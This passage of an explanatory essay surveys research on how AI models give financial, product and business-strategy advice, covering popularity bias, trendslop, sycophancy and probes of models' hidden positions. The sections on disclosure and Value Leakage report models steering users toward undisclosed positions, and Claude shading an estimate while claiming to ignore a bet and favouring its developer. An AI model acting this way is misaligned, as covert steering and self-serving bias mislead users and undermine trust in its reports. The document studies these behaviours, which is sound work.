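| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | +0.07 |

Ross and Lo suggest that search anchored the GPT-5.4 models to a common set of current products. If so, whatever ranks highly on the web today could influence advice even if it was never in the training text. Testing this would require comparing the pages the models found with the products they chose.

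Search had an uneven effect on heuristic collapse. For cash and savings, risk tolerance's share in GPT-4o's surrogate fell from 82.4 to 42.1 percent. For stocks, the paper reports that GPT-4o's concentration rose by 16 percent, but this conflicts with its appendix, where the top share falls from 88.2 to 80.8 percent. At that share, the concentration index can be at most 0.69, so it must have fallen from 0.78.

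### Newer models and the investment horizon

Soon after GPT-4's release, Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich found in *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* that the model's suggested portfolios reflected a client's risk tolerance but were "rather insensitive to the investment horizon." This omission is serious because someone investing for 30 years has much more time to recover from a crash than someone investing for five.

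More recent models do respond to the time horizon. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, Agliata and Hasso (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 the profiles of 1,000 invented clients, five times each. The models chose among three portfolios with 30, 60 or 90 percent in stocks. Risk tolerance had the strongest influence on all three models, followed by time horizon. The client's goal, income and age had much smaller effects. The profiles stated every fact plainly and the models had only three options, so part of the difference from earlier results may come from the test itself.

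The models often gave different advice for the same client. GPT-5.5 had an estimated 4 percent probability of recommending 90 percent stocks to a single 45-year-old man with moderate risk tolerance, a $300,000 income and 30 years to invest for retirement, compared with 17 percent for Claude and 37 percent for Gemini. Some facts also shifted their advice in opposite directions. Saving for education rather than retirement made the advice from GPT-5.5 and Gemini more cautious but made Claude's less cautious.

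All three models were more cautious with older clients. Agliata and Hasso suggest that text urging older people to protect their savings is more common than text urging young people to take more risk, which could explain some of this caution. They didn't test this, and they note that human raters may also have penalized risky advice to older people more heavily.

### How much one answer should count

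A model can also respond too strongly to a detail. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that asked US households the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009. The question had four possible answers, and 41 percent of households chose a different one the second time. The researchers gave seven models the profiles of 800 of these households twice, changing only the answer about risk.

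When a household's answer changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random variation between replies can't explain the larger shifts.

To estimate how much the advice should have moved, the researchers treated each answer as a true attitude plus noise. The correlation between the two years' answers, 0.47, serves as the answer's reliability, ρ. The other facts in the profile predict 21 percent of the variation in answers, which is *R*². When an answer changes, the best estimate of the person's attitude should change by this fraction of the difference:

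(ρ − *R*²) ÷ (1 − *R*²) = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. The estimate assumes that people's answers changed between the two surveys only because of noise, but the 2008 financial crisis came between them and probably changed some people's attitudes. It also assumes that a model told the answer is very reliable responds as it would to a perfectly accurate one. Even with a reliability of 0.8, higher than the researchers had seen for any single question of this kind, the advice of six of the seven models moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as it should have.

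The researchers then told the models that answers to the risk question were unreliable. The average recommendation for clients who had refused all risk rose from 4 to 22 percent stocks, while the averages for the two most adventurous groups fell by 6 to 8 percentage points. Giving the evidence less weight in the retailer's formula would likewise move every recommendation back toward the model's starting point. Here that starting point looks like a conventional, moderate portfolio, though the study didn't examine whether the models start there because such portfolios are popular in text. Most of the models also gave more weight to the client's age, so they weren't only returning to a fixed default.

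A clarifying question worked better than the warning. In a scripted test, the client gave a new answer, and the adviser asked whether it was deliberate. When the client said it was a mistake, the average unwanted change in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client confirmed the new answer, the models still responded to it fully. Real clients may reply less clearly.

### Rules of thumb in retirement advice

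People rarely describe themselves as neatly as researchers describe them in profiles. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had 1,000 US adults write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people's lives from age 22 to 89. For each simulated year, they took a request from someone in similar circumstances, inserted the simulated person's details and applied GPT-5.2's advice.

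The advice changed sensibly with much of what people wrote. When people mentioned economic conditions, usually worries about inflation or a recession, the recommended saving rate rose by about 4 percentage points. When they mentioned financial hardship, the rate fell by about 10 points.

Advice on spending in retirement varied much less. More than 98 percent of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4 percent of the person's assets. This is similar to the "4 percent rule", a guideline common among financial advisers. In the researchers' economic model of how people should spend their savings, almost no one withdrew less than 4 percent.

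This is stronger evidence than Ross and Lo's that a well-known rule can outweigh a person's circumstances. It still depends on the economic model being a good standard, and that model omits any wish to leave money to one's children. The study also didn't measure how often web pages recommend the rule.

Missing information doesn't seem to be the main reason the model relies on rules of thumb. People's descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only 34 percent included a dollar amount, so the model often had to fill gaps. But when the researchers added all the missing financial details to people's own requests, the advice stayed much the same. GPT-5.2 relied less on rules of thumb when they replaced the requests with their own prompt, which contained the financial details, stated assumptions about investment returns and taxes, and told the model to act as a professional trained in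 life-cycle planning. The way a user frames a question may therefore matter more than how many facts it includes.

All seven chatbots in a University of Georgia study also recommended withdrawing 4 percent when asked the same retirement question, according to *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026). The retiree was always 67, married and free of a mortgage, and the researchers changed only race and gender. The agreement shows that the 4 percent rule is common among chatbots, but a test of whether the advice depends on the retiree's circumstances would need to vary age, health or savings.

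### Stated needs and recommended brands

Shopping advice lets us compare popularity and stated needs more directly. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models to name up to five brands in each of five product categories, without telling them anything about the shopper. For cordless drills and hiking jackets, the models tended to favor premium brands, such as DeWalt and Patagonia, over mass-market ones. This resembles the preference in the retailer example, but it didn't hold in the other three categories.

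Craftsman drills and L.L.Bean jackets never appeared in these lists. The researchers then described shoppers whose needs the two brands might suit, without naming either brand. One was a teacher who wanted a tough, affordable waterproof jacket for school field trips. Finally, they wrote requests using language from the brands' marketing.

| Request | Lists including Craftsman | Lists including L.L.Bean |
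|---|---|---|
| Product only | 0% | 0% |
| Shopper's needs | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| Brand's marketing language | 81.3% | 88.5% |

The models clearly knew both brands, but they seldom mentioned L.L.Bean when given ordinary descriptions of a shopper's needs. The researchers had chosen two brands that started at zero, so their rates could only rise, and other brands may respond differently. Nobody judged which brands suited each shopper best, so L.L.Bean's 5.4 percent may be too low, or other brands may have been better choices for most of the shoppers.

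Malthouse and colleagues measured which brands models favor by scoring each brand's position in each list. A brand earned 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 if it was missing. A brand's average score had little consistent relationship with its *salience*, a measure of how readily consumers think of it. Carnival, Royal Caribbean and Disney were all salient cruise brands, but the first two were prominent in the lists while the models almost never recommended Disney.

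Google search interest predicted prominence best, with a correlation of 0.63 after the researchers transformed both measures to reduce the influence of extreme values. The second-best predictor is less certain. The amount of online conversation about a brand ranked second in the main analysis, which adjusted for the overlap between measures. In a standard regression without that adjustment, news coverage was a significant predictor and online conversation wasn't.

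Search interest measures attention rather than endorsement, and the researchers make no causal claim. They also measured these relationships only for requests that named a product and gave no other details. If search interest predicted recommendations just as well after shoppers explained their needs, that would be better evidence that popularity outweighed how well a product suited them.

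## How a model's own position reaches the user

A model can lean toward premium brands without recommending one. If an owner says they would rather cut costs, the model might argue for the premium brand anyway, help plan the cuts, or just list the pros and cons of each option. Pradhan and colleagues, who found the unstated preference for REST over GraphQL, measured how six models respond in such situations. They used 220 questions with no correct answer: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how much people should trust AI.

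### One question, four framings

For each question, the researchers prepared two opposing one-sentence answers. They then asked the model the question in four ways, which they call framings.

| Framing | What the prompt does |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | Gives both answers and asks which one the model would pick if it had to |
| Advocacy | Asks for the strongest good-faith argument for one answer |
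| Hypothetical | Says that someone has asked the user this question, that the user leans toward one answer, and that they want help thinking it through |
| Advice | Says that the user faces the decision personally, leans toward one answer and wants help thinking it through |

Every prompt started a new conversation, so a model's forced choice couldn't affect its later replies. The model's pick across six forced choices counts as its own position. In the other framings, it wrote three replies for each of the two answers. Two judge models scored each reply from −4 to +4, and the researchers set the signs so that positive scores favor the model's own position.

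Two numbers then summarize how the model treats users who lean in opposite directions:

own influence = (score when the user agrees with the model + score when the user disagrees) ÷ 2

ask influence = (score when the user agrees with the model − score when the user disagrees) ÷ 2

For example, Claude Sonnet 5's own position was that a small team should keep all its code in a single repository (a shared store for code and its history). Its reply to a user who already leaned that way scored +2.0. Its reply to a user who preferred several repositories scored +2.5, because it argued that the case for several is weaker for small teams. Own influence is (2.0 + 2.5) ÷ 2 = 2.25, and ask influence is (2.0 − 2.5) ÷ 2 = −0.25. The model nudged both users toward a single repository, and their preferences made almost no difference. If it had supported each user's preference equally, with scores of +2.5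 and −2.5, own influence would be 0 and ask influence 2.5.

A model that always backs the user as strongly as possible has an ask influence of 4 and an own influence of 0, which the researchers call *compliance*. *Conviction* is an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0. In *abstention*, both numbers are near zero because the replies favor neither side.

A model isn't necessarily wrong to keep its position when the user disagrees. GPT-5.6 Terra advised against standing in the aisle as soon as a plane lands, whether or not the user liked the idea, and most flight attendants would agree with that advice. Own influence measures whether the model's position persists despite the user's preference, not whether the position is good.

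### Compliance, conviction and abstention

All six models could argue for either side. In the advocacy framing, ask influence averaged 3.87 out of 4, and own influence was close to zero. The models differed when the user asked for help thinking. The table gives the results for policy questions in the hypothetical framing. Adding and subtracting the two measures gives the average score for each kind of user.

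| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Average score, user agrees with model | Average score, user disagrees | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 3.34 | −2.74 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 3.09 | −2.59 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.94 | −2.56 | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 2.93 | 0.11 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.98 | −0.36 | 89% |
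| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.60 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly complied, so supporters and opponents of a policy would each get more arguments for what they already thought. Sonnet and Muse abstained, while Grok argued for its own position the most. When asked whether governments should cancel student debt, Grok opened all six replies with "No", whichever way the user leaned.

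Grok overrode users only some of the time, although the paper describes it as overriding them. Its replies to users who disagreed with it averaged 0.11, which is almost neutral, yet very few of its replies lacked a verdict, so it must have sided with these users on some questions about as strongly as it opposed them on others.

Sonnet and Muse look alike in the table, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4 percent. Muse therefore had many strong positions that did not appear in its replies, while Sonnet had few strong positions at all.

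Models pressed their own positions hardest on moral dilemmas and least on policy. The paper says every model pressed more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on policy, but this can't be true of Grok, which scored 1.52 on policy out of a maximum of 4. It could be true of the average across models, which was about 0.44 on policy. When users faced the decision themselves, ask influence fell by about half a point on average and own influence stayed about the same. The researchers suspect the higher stakes made the models less deferential.

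Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used longer conversations and mostly different models, and found similar differences between developers. Scripted users revealed their views over several turns, asked whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 took a position in 93 percent of its answers. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), those positions averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma 4 took no position in any of its 900 answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users, but in about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else.

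For comparison, Timoneda asked about pineapple on pizza. All six systems, including Gemma, shifted toward the user's taste. Like the advocacy results, this suggests that abstaining on abortion comes from training or design, since the models can take sides.

### What users learn about the model's view

Pradhan and colleagues count a reply as *disclosing* if it states a view as the model's own. Replies did this 8 percent of the time in the hypothetical framing and 15 percent in the advice framing. The earlier figure, that 85 percent of replies arguing against the user never mention the model's view, comes from the hypothetical framing. When arguing against the user in that framing, Sonnet disclosed its view in 42 percent of replies, Grok in 1 percent and Muse in none.

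The 85 percent figure overstates how much disagreement is hidden. Grok's "No" on student debt counts as undisclosed because Grok presents it as fact, not opinion, but no user could miss the disagreement. In other cases, the model had no competing view to disclose. Models criticized the user's position 46 percent of the time when it conflicted with their own and 16 percent of the time when it matched. About a quarter of the critical replies (16 ÷ 62) therefore challenged a position the model itself had picked.

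The gap between 46 and 16 percent is better evidence that a model's position affects what users read. This effect can be hard to notice. Both of Sonnet's replies about repositories favored a single repository, but its offer to "pressure-test" each user's view sounded even-handed.

A model's preferences can also affect the facts it supplies. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. In one version, the user had a bet that required donating to a bad cause if the estimate exceeded 40 million and to a good cause otherwise. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows it starting at 54 million, insisting that it was ignoring the bet, and lowering its estimate until it reached 36 million. In a more practical test, a user considering a less interesting job asked for research on how much interesting work matters.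 Claude models' answers varied with the companies involved, in a way that favored their developer, Anthropic.

A retailer who asked only for statistics on brand loyalty could likewise get a selection that favors premium brands. But the biases Betley and colleagues found were often small. The team also developed most of its tests on Claude models, so the results don't provide a fair ranking of models.

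A slanted reply doesn't always change the reader's mind. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, randomly assigned US voters to discuss policy issues with models. When the researchers instructed a model to argue one side, attitudes shifted by over 10 percentage points more than in ordinary conversations. Without that instruction, they detected no persuasive effect and could rule out the smallest effect they had defined in advance as meaningful. But voters often have settled views on policy, and an owner choosing a strategy for the first time may be easier to sway.

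### Finding the position inside the model

Ministral's policy replies follow the user so closely that the model might seem to have no position of its own. Pradhan and colleagues checked this by examining the internals of the three open models, Ministral, Muse and Qwen.

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple yes-or-no classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. Here it predicted whether the answer named in the prompt matched the model's pick in the forced choice. The researchers tested each probe on questions that weren't in its training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing the model's picks.

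On policy questions, the probe correctly identified Ministral's position from its activations 88 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 53 percent, even though the model's replies barely showed that position. Probes trained on one framing also worked on the others, including advocacy, and probes trained on four domains worked on the fifth.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers averaged the activations for prompts that matched the model's position and for prompts that conflicted with it, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction in activation space. While the model processed the prompt and wrote its reply, they pushed its activations along this direction, against its own position. For instance, if the user disagreed with the model, the push made the activations more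 like those for a user who agreed.

In the hypothetical framing, this reversed the advice from two of the three models. Qwen's average score went from 1.29 in favor of its own position to 1.76 against it, and Ministral's reversed too. Muse, whose position was the hardest to read with a probe, barely changed. A push half as strong had a smaller effect, and a full-strength push in a random direction had almost none. In the advocacy framing, the models kept arguing for whichever side the prompt requested, though the influence of Qwen's own position rose from 0.03 to 0.50. The researchers conclude that a model represents whether it agrees with the user in every framing, but that this affects the reply only in some framings.

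The full push was three times the normal gap between agreement and disagreement, which is far from ordinary operation. About half of Ministral's replies were garbled at that strength, and the researchers excluded them. The half-strength push is better evidence for Ministral, because 96 percent of its replies remained usable and they shifted in the same direction.

Deleting the direction left the advice unchanged, which is harder to explain. The researchers think the model may store the same information in several places. Until someone tests that, the experiment shows that activity along this direction can change the advice, but not that the advice normally depends on it. They also couldn't run these tests on GPT, Grok or Sonnet, because they had no access to those models' activations.

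### Why web frequency can't be the whole explanation

These models probably learned from broadly similar web text, though nobody outside the companies can check this in detail. xAI used crawled public web pages for a slightly earlier model, according to its *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026). Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists public internet information among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the successor to the Sonnet model in the study. But no developer names the websites it crawls, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*.

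Models with similar training text treat the same user differently on policy questions, so the number of endorsements on the web doesn't determine advice by itself. A person who favors a policy that most writers oppose would usually get support from Ministral and no verdict from Muse. The same model can also argue for a policy when a user requests the argument, then argue against it when the user asks for help deciding. Its web training text is the same in both cases, so a count of endorsements can't explain the difference.

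Popularity could still explain the positions themselves. Suppose three models all lean toward the premium brand by 4 to 1, as in the retailer's example. When an owner wants to cut costs, the first model might support the plan, the second might object and the third might give a balanced list. A researcher who looked only at the replies might conclude that popular opinion had influenced just the second model, when all three have the same popularity prior. In the retailer's formula, *w* affects the model's leaning. Later training can affect how much of that leaning appears in the reply.

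Some evidence suggests that models share many positions. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested eight models available in 2024 with realistic writing requests on 212 political issues, such as a request for a blog post about AI regulation. The models' default stances were very similar on most issues. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the 2026 Swedish election, also found fairly similar profiles for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral. GPT differed mainly by being more neutral, and Grok differed on several proposals about migration, crime and gender. Shared web text could produce this pattern if some developers later trained their models away from the positions in that text. Similar post-training at most companies could also produce it.

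A developer can also change which users a model sides with while barely moving its average position. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 on abortion. When Grok 3 took a position, it sided with both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 sided only with conservatives. With refusals counted as the midpoint of the scale, the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72, so a test of average opinion would have largely missed the change. Public writing about abortion probably didn't change in a way that would explain this shift. A change in xAI's training is more plausible, though Timoneda couldn't determine whether the company intended the result.

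Pradhan and colleagues quote a few replies that appeal to common practice. One reply from Qwen, to a user who preferred Kubernetes, a complex system for running software, claimed that "industry best practice" favors simpler managed services. But as the loan applications showed, a model's stated reasons may not be what decided its answer. The study didn't try to find out where the positions came from. Researchers could do this by counting endorsements of both answers to each of the 220 questions and checking whether the counts predict the models' forced choices.

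### How forced choice can mislead

Many tests of models' leanings use forced choices, which can make a weak leaning look strong. Suppose 100 business owners ask a model for advice and it can answer freely. Of the owners, 80 hear that it depends, 15 hear that they should build a premium brand and 5 hear that they should cut costs. If a test forces the model to choose between the two strategies and the 15-to-5 ratio holds, it will pick the premium brand 75 percent of the time, five times as often as owners would hear that recommendation. The test also rules out advice to do some of both.

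Models often avoid choosing when they can. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time. When the researchers excluded neutral answers about values, the correlation between one large Llama model's ranking of values and its forced choices in specific dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. A forced choice can therefore reveal a consistent preference that has little effect when the model is free not to choose.

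The problem appears in other tests too. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) found that models answered a political questionnaire differently depending on whether and how researchers forced them to choose, and differently again in open-ended replies. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared models' value ratings with their later behavior across 5,144 situations. The ratings matched the models' choices between conflicting values well, but matched the text they wrote freely less well.

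Long conversations can further weaken a model's leaning. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in five-turn conversations with a simulated user, who either asked for the model's opinion or argued one side without asking. The 38 topics, in Brazilian Portuguese, ranged from wealth taxes to free will. The median model agreed with users on both sides for 50 percent of topics when they asked for its opinion, and for 79 percent when they argued instead. The paper describes this increase as two- to threefold, but the medians imply a factor of about 1.6. A model that picks the premium brand in a test might therefore give way to an owner who keeps arguing for lower prices.

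Direct questions can also understate a leaning. Two of the 13 models, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, took a consistent position more often in the debates than when users asked for one. Haiku did so on 60.5 percent of topics in the debates and 50 percent when asked. Nogueira and colleagues point out that a single question doesn't show how a leaning might add up over many tasks. The retailer may ask for a recommendation once, then use the same model to draft a business plan, a pitch to the bank and a year of advertisements, each of which could tilt slightly toward the premium brand.

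The hypothetical and advice framings are closer to real use than a forced choice, but they leave out the common case of a user who states no preference. Pradhan and colleagues also used one English template per framing, limited each conversation to a single reply, and turned the models' reasoning off or set it to the lowest level available. An owner who describes the stores without hinting at a preference and asks a model to think carefully might get different advice.

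## Business strategy advice

The retailer's 4-to-1 majority for premium brands is invented, but Levina, Angelo Romasanta and Llewellyn Thomas gave real models much the same choice and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. They coined *trendslop* for AI's tendency to pick fashionable ideas over reasoned solutions.

### The trendslop experiments

The researchers tested seven systems: ChatGPT, GPT-5 through its programming interface, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. Each system had to choose between two options on seven strategic questions, which the researchers call tensions, and its result on each tension is an average over 50 runs.

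| Tension | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration or exploitation | Fund new markets and breakthrough innovations | Get more out of the existing business |
| Centralization or decentralization | Keep authority at headquarters | Give local units more control |
| Short term or long term | Secure this quarter's earnings | Invest for several years ahead |
| Competition or collaboration | Take market share from rivals | Enlarge the market with partners |
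| Radical or incremental innovation | Attempt risky changes that could redefine the industry | Improve current products steadily |
| Differentiation or commoditization | Charge more for something distinctive | Sell a standard product at the lowest cost |
| Automation or augmentation | Replace workers with technology | Use technology to extend what workers can do |

On most tensions, the models took the same side. They overwhelmingly recommended differentiation, consistently preferred augmentation, and almost always favored the long term. They differed substantially only on exploration versus exploitation. ChatGPT favored exploration, while other models leaned more toward exploitation, according to *AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study.

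The researchers ran over 15,000 more trials on ChatGPT to test whether better prompts would help. They reversed the options, told the model it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, or promised a reward for success. For differentiation and augmentation, no prompt change lowered the favored answer's share by 2 percent or more. On the other five tensions, answers shifted by about 22 percent on average, sometimes toward the model's usual choice and sometimes away from it. Option order accounted for most of this shift. Reversing the options made the favored answer 19 percent less likely.

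The order effect makes some of the original leanings hard to interpret. If a model recommends collaboration 80 percent of the time with the options in one order and 61 percent in the other, averaging the two in log-odds gives a leaning of 71 percent. A researcher who used only the first order would overstate the leaning. The leanings toward differentiation and augmentation persisted when the order was reversed, so they are the study's most secure results.

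In another set of over 15,000 trials, the researchers told ChatGPT what kind of organization was asking, such as a multinational, a technology startup, a bank or a nonprofit. Some prompts stated only the industry, while others described the organization in detail. Adding context shifted the share of favored answers by an average of 11 percent, again in both directions. Detailed descriptions weakened ChatGPT's leanings but did not remove them.

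Rogelberg describes the study as testing seven models across 15,000 simulations, but both of the large experiments used only ChatGPT. The evidence that prompts and context make little difference therefore comes from a single system. A small pilot replication, *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, suggests that context can matter much more. It tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four of the tensions with three types of prompt, using 240 runs in total, or only about 40 for each combination of model and prompt type. Details about a specific organization completely reversed GPT-4o's recommendation, and its share of direct answers rose from 72 to 98 percent.

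Company names can also affect the advice. In *Exploring Bias and Flexibility in LLM Strategic Decision-Making*, Choi gave models six scenarios based on the history of the carmaker Tesla, with and without the company's name. Models chose technology leadership too often overall, and naming the company changed their choices, possibly because a model that recognizes Tesla can draw on what it has read about how the company's strategy turned out. It could not do this for a retailer with an unknown chain.

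### When low costs beat a premium brand

Under Porter's theory, recommending differentiation to nearly everyone is a problem, because which strategy is more profitable depends on the customers. The table gives invented figures for a chain selling one product in a market where a typical rival spends $8 per item and charges $10.

| Strategy | Cost per item | Price | Profit if shoppers compare prices | Profit if shoppers value the brand |
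|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | $6.00 | $9.00 | 100 items, $300 | 60 items, $180 |
| Premium brand | $9.00 | $13.00 | 30 items, $120 | 80 items, $320 |
| A bit of both | $8.00 | $10.50 | 50 items, $125 | 50 items, $125 |

The premium brand earns $4 per item and the low-cost chain earns $3, so the premium brand needs to sell three-quarters as many items to earn as much. It sells far fewer than that when shoppers compare prices. Levina and colleagues cite Walmart and Costco as companies that grew very large by keeping costs low.

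The last row is what Porter called "stuck in the middle". The chain spends too much to match the lowest price and too little to justify the highest one. Pursuing either strategy makes the other harder, because low costs come from plain stores, few staff and bulk orders of a small range, while a premium brand needs attractive stores, attentive staff and goods that shoppers can't find elsewhere.

The figures assume that the two strategies conflict, which is the part of the theory experts dispute. If a chain could keep its costs at $6 and still charge $13, combining the strategies would be the best choice. Southwest and Nike each managed some version of this.

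### Recommendations to do both

When the researchers did not require ChatGPT to pick a side, it often recommended both options, such as differentiation and cost leadership. They call this the "hybrid trap" and advise managers to treat such a recommendation as a red flag. They think it sounds balanced but leaves a firm without a clear direction, as in the last row of the table.

This warning applies better to some tensions than to others. Radical and incremental innovation compete for money, but pursuing both doesn't require a firm to be both cheap and expensive. A firm can pay for steady improvements to its current products and still fund one risky project, an ability management scholars call *ambidexterity*.

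Advice to "do both" can also mean different things. The owner of the discount stores could raise quality and prices a little everywhere, open a separate premium chain under another name, or cut costs now and build a brand later. Only the first is clearly the mistake Porter described, so a researcher who counts all three as hybrids will overestimate how much of the advice is bad.

A forced choice can't reveal any of this advice, which may be poor but isn't simply the popular option.

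### From a leaning to its cause

Levina and colleagues attribute the leanings to training text, arguing that models reflect tens of thousands of blog posts about standing out in the market rather than Porter's original work. Rogelberg goes further, writing that AI repeats key phrases "based on how often it encountered them" in training. But Levina's team didn't count endorsements in any body of text, so the study documents the leanings without showing that they match popular opinion.

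The researchers offer a second explanation, that models favor words with pleasant associations. "Augmentation" and "collaboration" sound empowering, while "automation" and "centralization" sound oppressive. This preference wouldn't depend on how many writers recommend a strategy, so a model could prefer the word "differentiation" even if most business writers recommended low prices.

"Commoditization" is an especially unattractive name for cost leadership. The word usually describes a market that firms generally try to avoid, in which customers see rival products as interchangeable, so no seller can charge more than the others. The article describes the option as accepting "price-taker status", whereas Porter's cost leader has a real advantage because its costs are lower than its rivals'. A model that advises against commoditization may still rate low costs as valuable.

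Other descriptions in the article are similarly uneven. The short-term option secures earnings "to satisfy equity markets", while the long-term option brings "sustained competitive advantage". If the prompts used similar wording, many sensible people would also have chosen the long-term option.

Some of the models' leanings may be sound defaults. Only one chain in a market can have the lowest costs, but several can be distinctive in different ways. If the owners of ten competing chains each ask a model what to do and give no details, differentiation could be the best guess for most of them. An adviser who wanted to be right as often as possible would then recommend it to all ten, regardless of what blogs said. The roughly even split that Levina and colleagues expected from a neutral model isn't necessarily better advice. This reasoning no longer applies once an owner supplies details that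 favor competing on low costs.

As on policy questions, disagreement between models suggests that web text doesn't fully explain their advice. The researchers describe exploration as the more exciting option, and startup culture celebrates it, yet other models leaned more toward exploitation than ChatGPT did.

The pilot replication also found that, when instructed to argue for particular positions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to comply 75 percent of the time and GPT-4o 27.5 percent. Claude kept favoring collaboration even when told to argue for aggressive competition. The pilot's author attributes this to values that Claude acquired in reinforcement learning. If that is right, at least some of Claude's preference for collaboration comes from its developer's choices.

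The study also has no expert baseline, so it can't show whether models favor augmentation any more than experienced executives do.

### What an 11 percent shift can hide

The average size of the shift from adding context doesn't show whether the advice got better. Suppose a model recommends the premium brand 85 percent of the time on the bare question. With context, one version lowers this to 74 percent for chains that should cut costs and raises it to 96 percent for chains that should go premium. Another version does the reverse. Both shift by 11 percentage points on average, even though context improves the first version's advice and worsens the second's.

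A drop of 11 percentage points can also represent different responses to evidence, depending on where it starts. A drop from 55 to 44 percent cuts the odds by a factor of 1.6, while a drop from 95 to 84 percent cuts them by a factor of 3.6, from 19 to 1 to about 5 to 1. The second drop is a stronger response than the retailer's 3-to-1 facts would justify, even though five out of six owners would still hear the popular recommendation.

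Some of the context may also have given little evidence about which option was better. Knowing that a company is a bank doesn't settle whether it should compete on price, so a model may be right to barely change its answer. The result is more troubling for the detailed descriptions, but only if they included facts that clearly favored the less fashionable option. Scoring each shift as toward or away from the better option would have shown whether the models used the context well.

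### An experiment that could settle the question

A better version of the trendslop study would use an open model with searchable training text, so that researchers could count how often writers endorse each option. In the original study, the options that sound best are also the ones the researchers believe are most popular. Separating the effect of popularity from that of sounding good requires tradeoffs on which most writers recommend the duller-sounding option. Keeping a cash reserve instead of spending everything on growth might be one example.

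The researchers could base each case on a small simulated market, like the one in the table of prices and costs, so that they know which strategy earns more. Similarly, Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, generated data on hospital mergers with the true effects built in, then asked 14 models to analyze it. The models most likely to reach the right conclusion from a neutral prompt often shifted most when the prompt hinted at a desired result. The retailer's cases should therefore leave out what the owner hopes to hear.

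With 40 tradeoffs, two opposing sets of facts, two orders, two sets of labels and 30 replies to each version, the experiment would need 9,600 replies per model. That is fewer than either of the large experiments on ChatGPT. The results would go into an expanded version of the retailer's formula:

log-odds of recommending A over B = *w* × log(endorsements of A ÷ endorsements of B) + *c* × (pleasantness of A's label − pleasantness of B's) + *f* × (profit from A − profit from B) + effect of order

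People who hadn't seen the models' answers would rate how pleasant each label sounds. The three weights then separate the explanations that the original study runs together, because each predicts a different pattern:

| Source of the leaning | After renaming "commoditization" as "low-cost leadership" | After adding facts that strongly favor low costs | On a tradeoff where most writers endorse the duller option |
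|---|---|---|---|
| Number of endorsements | Little change | Advice may shift too little | Model favors the duller option |
| Pleasant wording | Leaning shrinks | Advice may shift too little | Model favors the more exciting option |
| Sound default | Little change | Advice reverses | Model favors whichever usually works |

Strategy experts would answer the same questions for comparison. To test causation, the researchers could continue pretraining two copies of the model, one on articles praising low-cost firms and one on articles praising premium brands, much as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese news. The copies should then give different advice on cases that neither set of articles mentions.

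### Fashion among human advisers

Managers followed trends long before they had chatbots. Eric Abrahamson's *Management Fashion* (1996) attributes this to pressure on managers to look both rational and up to date when it is often unclear which techniques work. Consultants, business schools, management gurus and the business press compete to supply techniques that seem to be the latest progress. A technique can spread because adopting it looks like good management, then fade when something newer comes along. Abrahamson's best-known example is the quality circle, a group of workers who meet regularly to solve problems in their own department. American business writing was full of praise for quality circles around 1980, but interest collapsed within a few years.

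Rogelberg recounts a harsher criticism from economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, who argue in *The Big Con* that consulting firms often create an "impression of value" and little else. An owner who distrusts a chatbot's preference for premium brands might therefore pay a consultant and get the same recommendation.

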